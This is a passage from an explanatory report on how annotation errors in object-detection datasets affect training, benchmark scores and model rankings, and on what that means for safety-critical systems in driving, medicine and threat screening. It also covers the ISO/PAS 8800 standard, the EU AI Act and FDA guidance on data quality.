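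In other ways, artificial errors are more severe than human ones. Matching masks in COCO and LVIS have an average IoU of 0.82, and even for small objects it is 0.77, so human outlines differ much less than a box and its copy moved to a random position. Human class errors are also milder. In *Sfumato Supervision*, 89% of the class disagreements were between related categories, such as two kinds of vehicle. Random replacements will often turn a person into a vehicle, which may explain part of the large fall in Chan's safety-weighted score.

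Artificial noise can thus make label errors seem either more or less harmful than they are. There is good evidence that artificial and real errors behave differently. Penquitt and colleagues found that software for detecting label errors, which had done well on artificial errors, struggled with the real ones in their four datasets. This does not show which kind harms an object detector more. To find out, researchers would have to train one detector on labels with human errors and another on labels with the same number and kinds of artificial errors, then score both on the same corrected labels.

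Until then, simulations are more useful for showing how sensitive a detector is to a particular kind of error than for predicting how much a team would gain by correcting its own dataset. The small gains from some of the COCO relabellings suggest that random human errors lower the average score only modestly. Annotators could still seriously reduce detection of a small group of objects by consistently overlooking them, with little effect on the average.

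### Can more data make up for worse labels?

*Annotation Quality Versus Quantity for Object Detection and Instance Segmentation* trained three models on different numbers of images, with different amounts of misplaced, missing and wrongly classified labels. Adding images with poorer labels still helped, but it helped less as the labels got worse.

Cheap labels are not always the better purchase. A team has to compare what the same money would buy, which depends on how long good labels take. Li spent 5 hours drawing tight boxes on 1,225 photographs, and an annotator could have drawn loose ones on about 4,100 in that time. If loose boxes are good enough for the task, the larger set would probably produce a better detector. For COCO-ReM, refined labels improved the score more than a larger model did, which suggests that better labels can also save computing time.

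However, adding more images helps only with random errors. If the labelling rules leave out everyone under 20 pixels tall, a few hundred completely labelled images could improve detection of those people more than many thousands labelled under those rules.

### Which detectors suffer most?

Newer designs generally score higher when trained on bad labels, but their scores don't always drop by less. Ryoo and colleagues added all four kinds of error to the training labels of several detectors. RetinaNet, FCOS and ATSS find and classify objects in one stage, while Faster R-CNN uses two. DINO, from 2022, is a transformer.

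| Detector | mAP without added errors | With 20% of each error | With 40% of each error | Share kept at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 26.6 | 1.0 | 71% |
| RetinaNet | 36.5 | 27.6 | 1.8 | 76% |
| FCOS | 36.5 | 29.7 | 9.0 | 81% |
| ATSS | 39.4 | 32.4 | 11.8 | 82% |
| DINO | 49.0 | 36.5 | 15.5 | 74% |

DINO had the highest score at every error rate, which is why Ryoo and colleagues describe it as robust, but it led mainly because it started with a higher score. At a 20% error rate, it lost 12.5 points, more than any other detector in the table, and kept a smaller share of its score than the three one-stage detectors.

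Faster R-CNN may lose more performance because both of its stages learn from the faulty labels. The loss also depends on the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Replacing Faster R-CNN's standard ResNet-50 with the more recent ConvNeXt raised the share of performance it kept at 20% label error from 71% to 81%, while a replacement that learns where in the image to look lowered it to 66%.

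Chan and colleagues also conclude that one-stage detectors cope better in scenes with many objects, but their evidence comes mostly from a single dataset. A version of YOLOv3 did better than Faster R-CNN on COCO-Traffic, which has about seven objects per image. Faster R-CNN had the higher safety-weighted score on chest X-rays, with about five objects per image, and also did better on simulated streets, with only one or two.

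Most of these detectors are now old. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, and few engineers would choose YOLOv3 for a new system. The exact performance losses are therefore not reliable estimates for current detectors, but the reasons behind them still apply to any detector trained on bounding boxes.

Newer detectors still seem to learn their annotators' habits. In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues trained several detectors on the original KITTI labels, then scored them on those labels and on their own more complete set. Faster R-CNN scored 65.3 on the original labels and 26.7 on the new ones. YOLOv8 fell from 74.7 to 26.7, and RT-DETR, a fast transformer, from 78.5 to 27.3. The newer detectors' clear lead over Faster R-CNN almost disappeared on the new labels.

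Grounding DINO, a detector that takes object names as text and had not been fine-tuned on KITTI, improved from 29.2 to 39.4 on the new labels, so the added objects were not simply too hard to see. The models trained on KITTI had apparently learned to leave out much of what its annotators left out, which raised their scores on the original test labels.

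## Can test results be trusted when test labels contain errors?

A test score measures how closely a detector agrees with the test labels. If those labels contain errors, a detector can lose points for being right and gain points for repeating the annotators' mistakes. How much this matters depends on how the score is used. The better of two detectors may still score higher despite the label errors, even when the test fails to count most of the people that both detectors miss.

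### How a label error changes the score

Suppose the annotators of a test image overlooked a man behind a parked van. If the detector finds him, its prediction matches no annotated box and counts as a false alarm. If the detector misses him too, the test records no error. If an annotator labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian and the detector correctly reports a cyclist, the test counts two errors, a false alarm for cyclists and a miss for pedestrians.

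Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, of whom annotators labelled 900. A detector misses 1% of the labelled pedestrians and half of the unlabelled ones, who tend to be smaller, darker or more hidden.

| Pedestrians | Number | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| Unlabelled | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 941 | 59 |

The test reports a miss rate of 9/900, or 1%. The true rate is 59/1,000, or 5.9%. In general,

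true miss rate = (1 − u) × m1 + u × m2

where u is the share of people without a label, m1 is the miss rate for labelled people and m2 is the miss rate for unlabelled people. If the annotators had skipped 100 people at random, m1 and m2 would be about the same and the reported rate would be roughly right. The error comes from annotators and detectors overlooking the same people. A larger test set with the same kind of labels would only give a more precise estimate of m1.

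The missing labels also distort precision. Even if the detector raises no real false alarms, the 50 unlabelled people it found count as false alarms, so its measured precision is 891/941, or 94.7%. A better detector might find 90 of the 100 unlabelled people and do equally well on the labelled people. Its true miss rate would be only 1.9%, but its measured miss rate would still be 1% and its measured precision would drop to 90.8%, so it would score worse than the first detector, which is more dangerous because it misses more people.

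### Six detectors on two sets of labels

Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors against the original labels of four datasets and against their own labels, which they call validated. They counted only objects for which one class had a probability of at least 0.8. Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and OWL-ViT take object names as text and were not fine-tuned on these datasets. The other three detectors were trained on each dataset's original labels. Each cell gives the mAP@50:95 on the original labels, then on the validated ones.

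| Detector | COCO | Cityscapes | KITTI | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 / 52.1 | 34.2 / 43.8 | 29.2 / 39.4 | 80.0 / 73.8 |
| YOLO-World | 44.5 / 43.8 | 24.1 / 30.4 | 19.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 65.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 / 28.6 | 11.6 / 13.8 | 9.3 / 9.6 | 52.8 / 49.2 |
| RT-DETR | 52.4 / 47.2 | 38.2 / 42.5 | 78.5 / 27.3 | 70.3 / 64.2 |
| YOLOv8 | 51.7 / 47.8 | 38.1 / 44.4 | 74.7 / 26.7 | 74.4 / 67.4 |
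| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 / 43.1 | 35.9 / 41.0 | 65.3 / 26.7 | 61.2 / 55.6 |

On COCO, the scores fell by up to 5.2 points, mostly because of smaller objects. Grounding DINO's score on small objects fell from 40.1 to 28.0, while its score on large ones hardly changed. On Cityscapes, every score rose, partly because the validated labels leave out doubtful objects. When Penquitt and colleagues lowered the required probability to 0.5, RT-DETR scored 39.1 on Cityscapes, barely more than its 38.2 on the original labels.

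They describe the rankings as largely stable, which is fair for COCO and Pascal VOC. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six detectors, only two changed order on COCO and one on Pascal VOC. In both COCO pairs, the two detectors had been within 3 points of each other. Rankings were less stable on the street datasets, with three pairs changing order on each. Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first on KITTI and from fourth to second on Cityscapes.

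### Why do scores on KITTI collapse?

RT-DETR lost 51 points on KITTI. It may have missed objects, or it may have learned labelling rules that differ from those of the new test. To distinguish between these explanations, Penquitt and colleagues retrained the detectors on the validated labels. RT-DETR then scored 34.1 points higher on the validated test labels and 44.0 points lower on the original ones. The other two fine-tuned detectors changed in the same way.

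Retraining recovered about two thirds of the performance RT-DETR had lost, so most of the drop came from a mismatch between the labeling rules used for training and testing. The rest probably came from a harder test, with many more small and distant objects, and perhaps from less consistent labels for those objects.

The labeling rules seem to differ in more than minimum object size. RT-DETR's score on large objects also fell, from 80.2 to 44.4, although few tall objects were missing from the original labels. One possible reason is that the mean gives all seven classes equal weight, so a change to a rare class can affect it a lot. For example, the number of labeled seated people in the test images rose from 40 to 229.

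A mismatch of rules can still be dangerous, because a detector that has learned to ignore the people in KITTI's "don't care" regions may also ignore such people on the road. The retraining experiment can't show which labels are better, because each detector does best on the labels it was trained on. Grounding DINO was trained on neither set, so its higher score on the validated labels is better evidence in their favour.

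The test images might also have been too similar to the training images. KITTI's organisers withhold the official test labels, so Penquitt and colleagues split the 7,481 labelled images into 5,984 for training and 1,497 for testing. No image was in both sets, but KITTI's images come from video, and the paper does not report whether neighbouring frames stayed in the same set. If they did not, a detector could have trained on images of the same parked cars taken a moment earlier, with labels from the same annotators. This would inflate both the 78.5 on the original labels and the score after retraining, but it would not explain why Grounding DINO improved.

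Testing a detector on a separate set of labels can show whether it has learned something useful or only one dataset's labeling patterns. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* compares a detector trained on COCO's original labels with one trained on corrected labels. Training on the corrected labels seemed to make the detector worse on COCO's own test labels but better on three other sets.

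| Test labels | Trained on original COCO | Trained on corrected COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Original COCO | 45.3 | 43.3 |
| Sama-COCO | 44.7 | 45.7 |
| Objects365 | 28.8 | 30.2 |
| Pascal VOC | 62.4 | 62.9 |

The gains are small, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of them. Still, a team with only the original COCO test labels would probably have rejected the corrected training labels.

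### Can label errors change which model wins?

Correcting or removing label errors in ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, and in CIFAR-10 did not change the ranking of the models tested. This reassuring finding is the main result of the best-known study of the question, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), although the study is often cited as evidence that label errors reorder models. It examined ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five people checked each one, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and in ImageNet about 6% were.

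The ranking changed only when the researchers increased the share of mislabelled images in the test. On ImageNet with corrected labels, an increase of 6% was enough for ResNet-18, a small network, to overtake the larger ResNet-50. The larger models had learned more of the annotators' systematic mistakes. On the mislabelled images, their predictions matched the wrong labels more often, and the corrected labels less often, than those of the smaller models.

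The share of mislabelled test images can change which of two models is more accurate. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a large model predicts the true class for 80% of correctly labelled images and 20% of mislabelled ones, while a small model does so for 75% and 50%. If 6% of the images are mislabelled, the large model is more accurate overall, at 76.4% to 73.5%. If 20% are mislabelled, the small model is more accurate, at 70% to 68%. A team that scores both models on the uncorrected labels would not notice the change in ranking.

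Evidence of changed rankings is stronger in object detection. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* rescored fifty detectors on COCO's test images with refined masks, and many pairs changed order. For example, a ViTDet model scored higher than a Mask2Former model on the original masks but lower on the refined ones. Mask2Former draws sharper outlines, which lost points when the annotators' outlines were coarse. The researchers made the refined masks with SAM, a program that outlines objects, so the new scores may partly reward outlines that resemble SAM's. However, they also inspected every mask in the test set.

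All fifty detectors scored higher on the refined masks, while all six detectors in the 2026 comparison scored lower on the validated COCO boxes. The two results are compatible because the projects changed the labels in different ways. Sharper outlines alone raised the average score of four strong detectors from 49.6 to 57.3. Adding missing objects then lowered it to 55.6, although the paper attributes this drop to the larger test set. Penquitt and colleagues added far more objects, many of them small.

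Label errors can also change the ranking of models that answer questions about images. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels in a test of whether models can tell if a given object appears in a COCO photograph. The original "yes" labels contained more errors than the "no" labels, and correcting the errors changed the ranking substantially. Many of the models were right more than 90% of the time on both kinds of question, so a few wrong labels could decide their order.

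Label errors tend not to change model rankings when the models' scores are far apart and the errors affect all the models in the same way. Rankings are less reliable when the scores are close, or when only some models have learned the annotators' habits. A one-point lead on a single set of labels is therefore weak evidence that a detector is better.

### How much do imprecise boxes matter?

A test can also be unreliable when annotators have found every object, because their boxes are slightly off. Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung (2025), in *Noise-Aware Evaluation of Object Detectors*, estimate how far this could shift a score. They use the fact that 1 − IoU behaves like a distance, so going directly from one box to another is never longer than going through a third. If e is the distance between the annotated box and the true one, then

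IoU with the true box lies between (IoU with the annotation − e) and (IoU with the annotation + e)

Nobody knows the true box, so they estimated e by comparing COCO's original boxes with corrected ones from an earlier relabelling project. After they removed outliers, 165,840 pairs remained, with an average IoU of 0.89. They fitted a statistical distribution to the differences between the corners and calculated the average e for each box size. This average is about 0.24 if both sides are shorter than 32 pixels and 0.02 if both are at least 96 pixels long.

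Suppose a detection has an IoU of 0.6 with the annotation. For a large object, the estimated IoU with the true box is between 0.58 and 0.62, so the detection passes a threshold of 0.5 anywhere in that range. For a small object, the estimate is between 0.36 and 0.84, so the detection could pass or fail.

Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung then scored 18 detectors twice more, once with every IoU raised by e and once with every IoU lowered by e. At a threshold of 0.5, the average gap between the two scores was 1.1 points for large objects, 3.4 for medium ones and 13.5 for small ones. At a threshold of 0.95, every detector's lower score for small objects was zero. The largest YOLOv10 model scored 54.4 averaged over all thresholds and sizes, compared with 44.3 when the IoUs were lowered and 63.0 when they were raised.

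These ranges probably exaggerate the uncertainty due to imprecise boxes, because they are calculated as if every error moved the score in the same direction. In practice, some errors raise a detector's score and others lower it. One detector may also be reliably better than another even if their ranges overlap, because both are scored against the same test labels. The method reversed one ranking on small objects, but those two detectors were only 0.6 points apart.

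In other ways, the ranges may be too narrow. They cover only errors in the position of boxes, not missing objects or wrong classes. The value of e comes from just five classes, and from corrected boxes that may not all be independent of the originals. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst found suspiciously many perfect matches between the original and corrected boxes in the same data, which suggests that some may have been copied. Copied boxes would make the annotators seem more precise than they were.

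### Do labels set a ceiling on performance?

If two careful annotators disagree, no detector can match both perfectly. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst use this disagreement to estimate the highest score a detector could reach on a dataset, which they call label convergence. LVIS includes 5,000 images with two independent sets of labels. They treated one set as the ground truth and the other as a detector's predictions, each with a confidence of 0.99, and calculated the mAP@50:95. They swapped the roles at random and repeated the calculation on 1,000 random samples of 500 images. The average mAP was 65.1, with a 95% range of 62.6 to 67.5.

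Co-DETR, the strongest detector in the researchers' 2024 comparison, scored 66.8 on the same images. The researchers concluded that models are now good enough for current detection problems and that inconsistent labels are the main limit.

The estimate assumes that the 5,000 images are typical of the dataset and that no group of annotators dominates it. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst acknowledge that if one group labelled most of the images in its own way, a detector could learn that group's habits and score above the ceiling.

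A detector could exceed it even without such a group. Suppose an image collection contains 100 objects, and each of two annotators independently boxes 90 of them and makes no other mistakes. Both will have boxed about 81 of the same objects, so one annotator scored against the other has a precision and a recall of about 90%. If every box has the same confidence, the average precision is roughly 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A detector that finds all 100 objects has a recall of 100% and a precision of 90% against either annotator, so its average precision is about 0.90. The detector scores higher because only one annotator's omissions count against it, while both annotators' omissions lower their score against each other. A detector can raise its average precision further by giving doubtful objects a lower confidence.

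The range of 62.6 to 67.5 describes samples of 500 images, so it is also wider than it should be for the full set. With all 5,000 images, the range would shrink to roughly 64.3 to 65.9 if the average stayed the same, and Co-DETR would already be slightly above it. The figure is better understood as a measure of how well people agree than as a strict ceiling.

Labels may not be the only remaining problem when a detector reaches that level, because a detector and an annotator can get the same score by making different mistakes. In one LVIS image, the annotators disagreed about whether a drawer was part of a cupboard. A detector could agree with one of them about the drawer but miss an object that both had boxed.

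The other datasets that Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst studied give less support to the claim that models are good enough. They estimated ceilings for these from Krippendorff's alpha, using a straight line fitted to other datasets:

mAP = 0.836 × α + 0.197

For the historical documents in TexBiG, the formula estimates that the labels limit scores to between 80.3 and 83.5, but the best model scored only 49.8. For chest X-rays, the estimated limit is 44.1 to 50.1, and the best model scored 31.4. The formula is rough, but its estimate for TexBiG would have to be 30 points too high for the labels to be what limits the best model's score.

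Detectors also still have trouble with small objects that people can identify. On the validated COCO labels, Grounding DINO scored 72.9 on large objects and 28.0 on small ones, even though the test included only objects whose class most annotators agreed on. Imprecise boxes explain some of this difference, and omissions in the training labels may explain more. A direct test would count the objects that both annotators boxed but the detector missed, because disagreement between the annotators could not explain those misses.

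## Why do label errors matter more in safety-critical systems?

A photo app that overlooks a person causes little harm, but a similar mistake can determine whether a car brakes or a hospital patient gets treatment. Some of the stages between a label and the final action can correct a label error, so the error causes harm only if it gets through all of them.

### From a label to the brakes

Suppose annotators skipped half of the distant pedestrians in a car's night-time training images. When the car later approaches such a person, the omission can affect each step:

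1. The detector gives the figure a confidence of 0.4 instead of 0.8, because half of the similar figures had no label.
2. The software drops every detection below a threshold, here 0.5.
3. The tracker links detections from successive frames into a path, but for this person it has nothing to link.
4. The planner predicts where tracked objects will go and brakes if one is likely to cross the car's path. Without a track, it has no reason to brake.

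A badly drawn box can delay braking even when the car does detect the person. A testing expert at a carmaker warned Saeeda and colleagues against "optimistic" boxes, because underestimating an object's size causes problems in collision avoidance. One possible reason is that a car with a single camera can estimate distance from the height of the box:

distance = focal length in pixels × real height / height of the box in pixels

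In images from one of the Grenoble cameras, an adult 50 metres away is 29 pixels tall. A detector that has learned to draw boxes 3 pixels too short would put that adult almost 56 metres away. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers the difference in 0.2 seconds. A perception expert in the same interviews mentioned clients who insist on "pixel-perfect accuracy like a 10-pixel margin". Ten pixels is about a third of this adult's height.

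### Which errors can later stages correct?

Tracking over several frames corrects chance misses well. If a detector finds a person in 90% of frames and its misses are independent, a tracker that needs three detections in five frames fails less than 1% of the time. Tracking is less effective when the detector scores someone too low because annotators skipped people who look similar, since the person looks much the same in the next frame and gets a similar score.

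The car will usually detect the person eventually, because the person looks larger and clearer as the car gets closer. But by then the car may be too close to stop in time. At 100 km/h, it travels almost 3 metres for every tenth of a second that detection is delayed.

Extra sensors have the same limitation if their detectors were trained on the same labels. The table shows a hypothetical case in which each detector misses 10% of people, and a person goes unnoticed only if every detector misses them. In the last column, annotators never labelled 2% of people, such as those crouching beside cars, so no detector learned to find them. The detectors' other misses are independent of each other.

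| Number of detectors | Missed if all misses are independent | Missed if 2% of people never had labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |

With independent misses, a third detector reduces the miss rate tenfold. With shared labels it hardly helps, because the rate can't fall below 2%.

Detectors can share labels even if they use different sensors. One of Saeeda's interviewees described projecting labels from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, onto camera images, where the labels sometimes failed to capture the object correctly. Lidar also returns few points from small objects, so an annotator working only with lidar data might overlook a distant child who is visible in the camera image. The camera's detector would then learn to treat that child as background.

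Automatic labelling could spread errors further. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports that large driving projects now use models to produce labels, and that human review is slow because the errors are unpredictable. If one such model labels the test images and every detector's training images, the detectors can learn to miss what it overlooks, and the test labels can omit the same things. A researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators had trusted these tools too much and "rubber-stamped" the tools' labels.

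A stage that does not learn from labels gives better protection. Radar measures distance and speed from reflections, so engineers could add a rule to brake for any solid object ahead, whatever its class, though the vehicle would then make more needless stops. Some newer driving systems learn to steer and brake from recordings of human drivers without explicitly detecting objects. Missing boxes should matter less to these systems, but a team that uses boxes to test them still depends on the labels.

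A driver or doctor can catch errors too, if they look for themselves. Annotators in the COCO relabelling project tended to accept whatever class the software suggested, and doctors may do the same with a detector's findings. A radiologist who examines the scan before seeing the software's answer probably checks it more independently. A driver, though, may have only a second or two to notice that the car isn't braking.

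### Why the cost of an error matters

Average scores don't reflect the consequences of a mistake. Chan and colleagues show this with a street photograph in which a detector found the bus but missed a person and reported a train that wasn't there. Its mAP was 0.57. The mAP would have been the same if the detector had found the person and called the bus a train, which is a much less serious mistake. The consequences also depend on where the object is, since a car must brake for a pedestrian directly ahead but not for one standing on the pavement.

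Engineers can allow for unequal costs when they set the confidence threshold. If p is the probability that a figure is a person, braking has the lower expected cost when

p × cost of hitting a person > (1 − p) × cost of a needless stop

which gives

threshold = cost of a needless stop / (cost of a needless stop + cost of hitting a person)

If hitting a person were only four times as bad as stopping needlessly, a ratio far too low for real use, a car should brake whenever the probability that a figure is a person exceeds 0.2. It should therefore brake for a figure with a 30% chance of being a person. But if annotators left half of such people unlabeled, the detector would give the figure a score of 0.15 and the car would drive on, even though the threshold correctly weighs the two errors.

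Chan and colleagues link five types of label error to road hazards:

| Label error | Example | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class in the same group | A bus labelled as a truck | The car ignores the rules for merging with a bus lane |
| Extra box | A street light labelled as a traffic light | The car brakes for a "red light" when the real light is green |
| Poor box | A box much wider than the object | The car avoids passing other cars even when it is safe |
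| Wrong class in a different group | A traffic light labelled as a person | The car stops in the middle of a junction |
| Missing box | A car without a label | The car ignores an oncoming car and hits it head-on |

These hazards are hypothetical. Chan and colleagues found the first two errors in a COCO photograph and added the other three to it themselves. They acknowledge that a detector trained on thousands of images may not repeat an occasional error. Still, the table shows why a team shouldn't rank errors only by their effect on mAP. Extra boxes reduced mAP the least in the experiments, but they could lead a car to stop unexpectedly at a green light and cause a crash.

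### Driving

The most dangerous label errors in driving are probably missing boxes for people the car must detect early, especially if annotators consistently skip the same kind of person. Unclear class definitions can have a similar effect. In Saeeda and colleagues' second paper, practitioners were unsure whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. If some annotators leave construction workers out, a detector may assign lower confidence to people in high-visibility clothing, who often work close to traffic.

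*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) shows missing labels in a driving dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, and warns that such errors can cause problems in perception and planning. The relabelling of KITTI and Cityscapes gives stronger evidence that missing labels are common, and the training experiments show that they reduce detection. But these studies measure detection, not braking, so they can't show how many label errors lead to a collision.

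Four industry experts who reviewed Saeeda's list of 18 error types singled out systematic mislabelling, missing rare cases, inconsistent labels and mismatched class definitions as the riskiest. One suggested rating each type by severity and probability, as engineers already do for mechanical failures. Four opinions are weak evidence, but the experts' concern about systematic errors agrees with the theory.

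### Medical imaging

In medicine, the ground truth for a test is usually called the reference standard, and the manufacturer has to decide how to establish it when experts differ. This choice can change the result considerably. In the retinal study, many lesions were marked by only one of the three specialists. A detector that finds one of these lesions raises a false alarm if the reference standard includes only lesions that at least two specialists marked, but is correct if the standard includes every lesion that anyone marked.

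A biopsy can settle whether a suspicious area is cancer, which makes it a better standard for labels than a vote among annotators. But doctors biopsy only areas that somebody already suspects. A tumour that everyone overlooked stays labelled as healthy tissue in the dataset unless a later scan reveals it.

The dangerous errors depend on what the doctor does next. In screening, a missing label teaches the detector to pass over a kind of tumour, while an extra label can lead to needless biopsies. In radiotherapy, the outline matters most, because it determines where the radiation goes. If every annotator draws the edge of a round tumour 3 mm too far in, and the tumour is 30 mm across, the outline leaves out almost half of its volume:

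1 − (12/15)³ = 0.49

Treatment planners add a safety margin, which can absorb some of this error, but they also need the margin to allow for the patient's movement.

Label disagreement is better documented in medicine than in the other two settings because researchers often ask several specialists to label the same scans. The evidence on harm is weaker. In the prostate experiment, random shifts of a few millimetres made little difference, but the experiment did not test outlines that were consistently too small.

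### Weapons and explosives

In a search for weapons or explosives, the worst label error is a missing label, because a bag or patch of ground that triggers no alarm may not be checked further. A wrong class can also be dangerous, for example if annotators label a live shell as a practice round and the clearance team handles it accordingly.

Real threats are so rare that even a low false alarm rate can lead to missed weapons. Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a weapon, and a detector finds 95% of weapons but also raises an alarm for 1% of other bags. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every weapon it finds. Screeners may get used to dismissing alarms, or the operator may raise the confidence threshold. Raising the threshold first excludes the weapons with the lowest scores, including any kind that annotators often overlooked.

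A threat detection team has the advantage that it can hide harmless replicas in bags or bury them in a test field, then label the images from its own records. These labels include objects that an annotator couldn't see, much as the clear underwater photographs revealed what the volunteers had missed in murky water. But staged scenes may be easier than real ones.

The evidence is limited. Li's comparison of tight and loose boxes around unexploded ordnance suggests that a detector can still work with imprecise boxes, but a missing box is more dangerous. The results for pedestrians may not apply to half-buried shells.

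### Why is it hard to trace an accident to a label?

To blame a label for an accident, an investigator has to show that the system would have acted differently if the label had been right. A trained network contains no record of which labels led to which score, so the investigator would need to correct the suspect labels, train the detector many times on both the original and corrected labels, and run each version on the recording of the accident. If 18 of 20 detectors trained on the corrected labels found the person, but only 3 of 20 trained on the originals did, the labels would be a likely cause. This test requires the original training images, the training code and a lot of computing time, which outsiders rarely have.

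The records may also be incomplete. An engineer at a carmaker told Saeeda and colleagues that teams labeling their own images often share details in meetings without writing them down, and that people easily forget them. If the written rules don't mention crouching people, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the annotators overlooked them or followed instructions to leave them out.

Most accidents have several causes. A public report that a car failed to recognise a pedestrian does not show whether the cause was a missing label, a dirty lens or a threshold that was too high. The experts who reviewed Saeeda's list asked for studies of real failures that link each type of label error to a measured severity. Without such studies, researchers have to estimate the risk from experiments on detectors.

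### What do the rules require?

#### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it divides the life of a dataset into six phases: requirements, design, implementation (which includes labelling), verification, validation and maintenance. Verification checks that the dataset meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it suits its purpose. The specification also lists properties a dataset should have, such as accuracy, completeness, representativeness and independence. Independence means, for example, that neighbouring video frames shouldn't be split between the training and test sets.

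The specification recommends a safety analysis of the dataset's requirements, design and implementation. One method applies words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset to identify possible faults, such as "no pedestrians at night". Another starts with a possible accident and works backwards through its possible causes, for example from a collision to a missed detection to a lack of labelled examples.

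Abbaspour and colleagues describe existing standards as high-level guidance, so they wrote example requirements that can be measured. One requires at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated. An image in which the annotator boxed only three of four people would presumably count as annotated, because the requirement doesn't cover whether annotations are correct.

Another of their requirements limits labelled pedestrians to 70% occlusion, so labelling a person who is 70.1% hidden violates it. No annotator can judge occlusion that precisely. The limit could also make the detector less safe, since Braun and colleagues found that a stricter limit on hidden area led detectors to miss more heavily occluded people. The validation phase matters because a requirement can be easy to verify and still be wrong for its purpose.

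#### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems, explicitly mentions annotation and labelling. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and testing data to be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible" for the system's purpose. The Act's introductory notes, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, apply this requirement to data sets "including the labels". The Commission's summary above the article omits "to the best extent possible", which makes the duty look absolute, but the summary is not legally binding.

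Article 10 gives no tolerable error rate and doesn't define what counts as an error when two careful annotators disagree. The EU's planned technical standards might clarify both, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development after two missed deadlines.

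In 2026, lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because of these delays. According to EUR-Lex, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

How Article 10 affects a product depends on which section of Annex I covers it. *Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists medical devices in Section A, so Article 10 will apply to high-risk AI in them from August 2028. The Commission may limit that duty where medical law already gives at least equal protection.

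Article 10 does not apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by Section B, which includes motor vehicles and civil aviation security. Instead, EU institutions must take the Act's requirements "into account" when they adopt certain further rules under the sector laws, according to *CHAPTER XIII* by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Europe's main rule on label quality will therefore apply only indirectly to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, perhaps the clearest example of a system that depends on good labels.

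#### US guidance on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends how to test software that helps radiologists find disease in images. A broader draft from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, concerns AI in medical devices. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) reports that, in the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to cover the reference standard and data annotation in their applications.

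This makes the manufacturer explain its choice, and the reviewers can question it. But the recommendations in both documents are nonbinding, so neither can impose a maximum label error rate or a fixed way of settling disagreements between doctors.

#### Would a maximum error rate help?

A single limit on label errors for the whole dataset would give little protection. One of Saeeda's interviewees mentioned a target of 95% annotation accuracy. A dataset could meet that target even if annotators had skipped half the distant people at night. A useful limit would apply separately to each group that the system must detect. It would also need a set method for finding missing objects, because a quick check finds fewer errors and makes the labels look better than they are.

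### Is it better to test the whole system?

There is a good case for spending less on perfect labels and more on testing the finished system. Safety depends on what the car does, and many label errors never affect that. A test on a closed track also avoids faulty test labels, because engineers who put a dummy in the road know it is there and can see whether the car stops. Such a test can reveal an error that every annotator and detector shares, which a comparison with the labels would miss.

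The main limitation is the number of tests. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, engineers need n encounters without a single failure, where

0.999ⁿ = 0.05

This gives about 3,000 encounters. The same assurance for children at dusk, wheelchair users at night and people behind parked vans requires about 3,000 for each group. Simulation makes it easy to run that many, but a detector may respond differently to simulated people than to real ones.

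If a car hits a dummy in a track test, the team still has to find out whether the labels, the threshold or the brakes were the cause. Fixing a labelling rule also takes less work before annotators have applied it to thousands of images. Tests of the whole system should carry more weight than label checks in deciding whether a car is safe enough to sell. Checking labels is most valuable when they mark people who are too rare in the data, or too varied in appearance, for the team to test on a track.

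## How can the uncertainty that labels cause in a model be measured?

When a detector gives a distant figure a score of 0.6, an engineer can't tell from the score alone what to improve. The image may be too blurred for anyone to be sure, in which case a sharper camera can help. The detector may have seen too few similar figures, in which case more images can help. Or annotators may have labelled such figures in different ways, and clearer rules can make the labels more consistent. To find out which fix is needed, a team has to collect several labels per object or train several models.

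### Why one label per object is not enough

Suppose a training set contains 100 figures that look alike to the detector, and 60 of them are labelled as pedestrians. The table gives three hypothetical explanations for this split, with the agreement that a second round of labelling would show under each.

| Source of uncertainty | What lies behind the 60 labels | Two annotators agree | One annotator agrees with their own earlier label |
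|---|---|---|---|
| Limited data | 60 clear pedestrians and 40 clear posts, which the detector hasn't yet learned to tell apart | 100% | 100% |
| Ambiguous images | 100 blurs, each of which any annotator calls a pedestrian 60% of the time | 52% | 52% |
| Labelling rules | 60% of annotators box every such figure and 40% box none | 52% | 100% |

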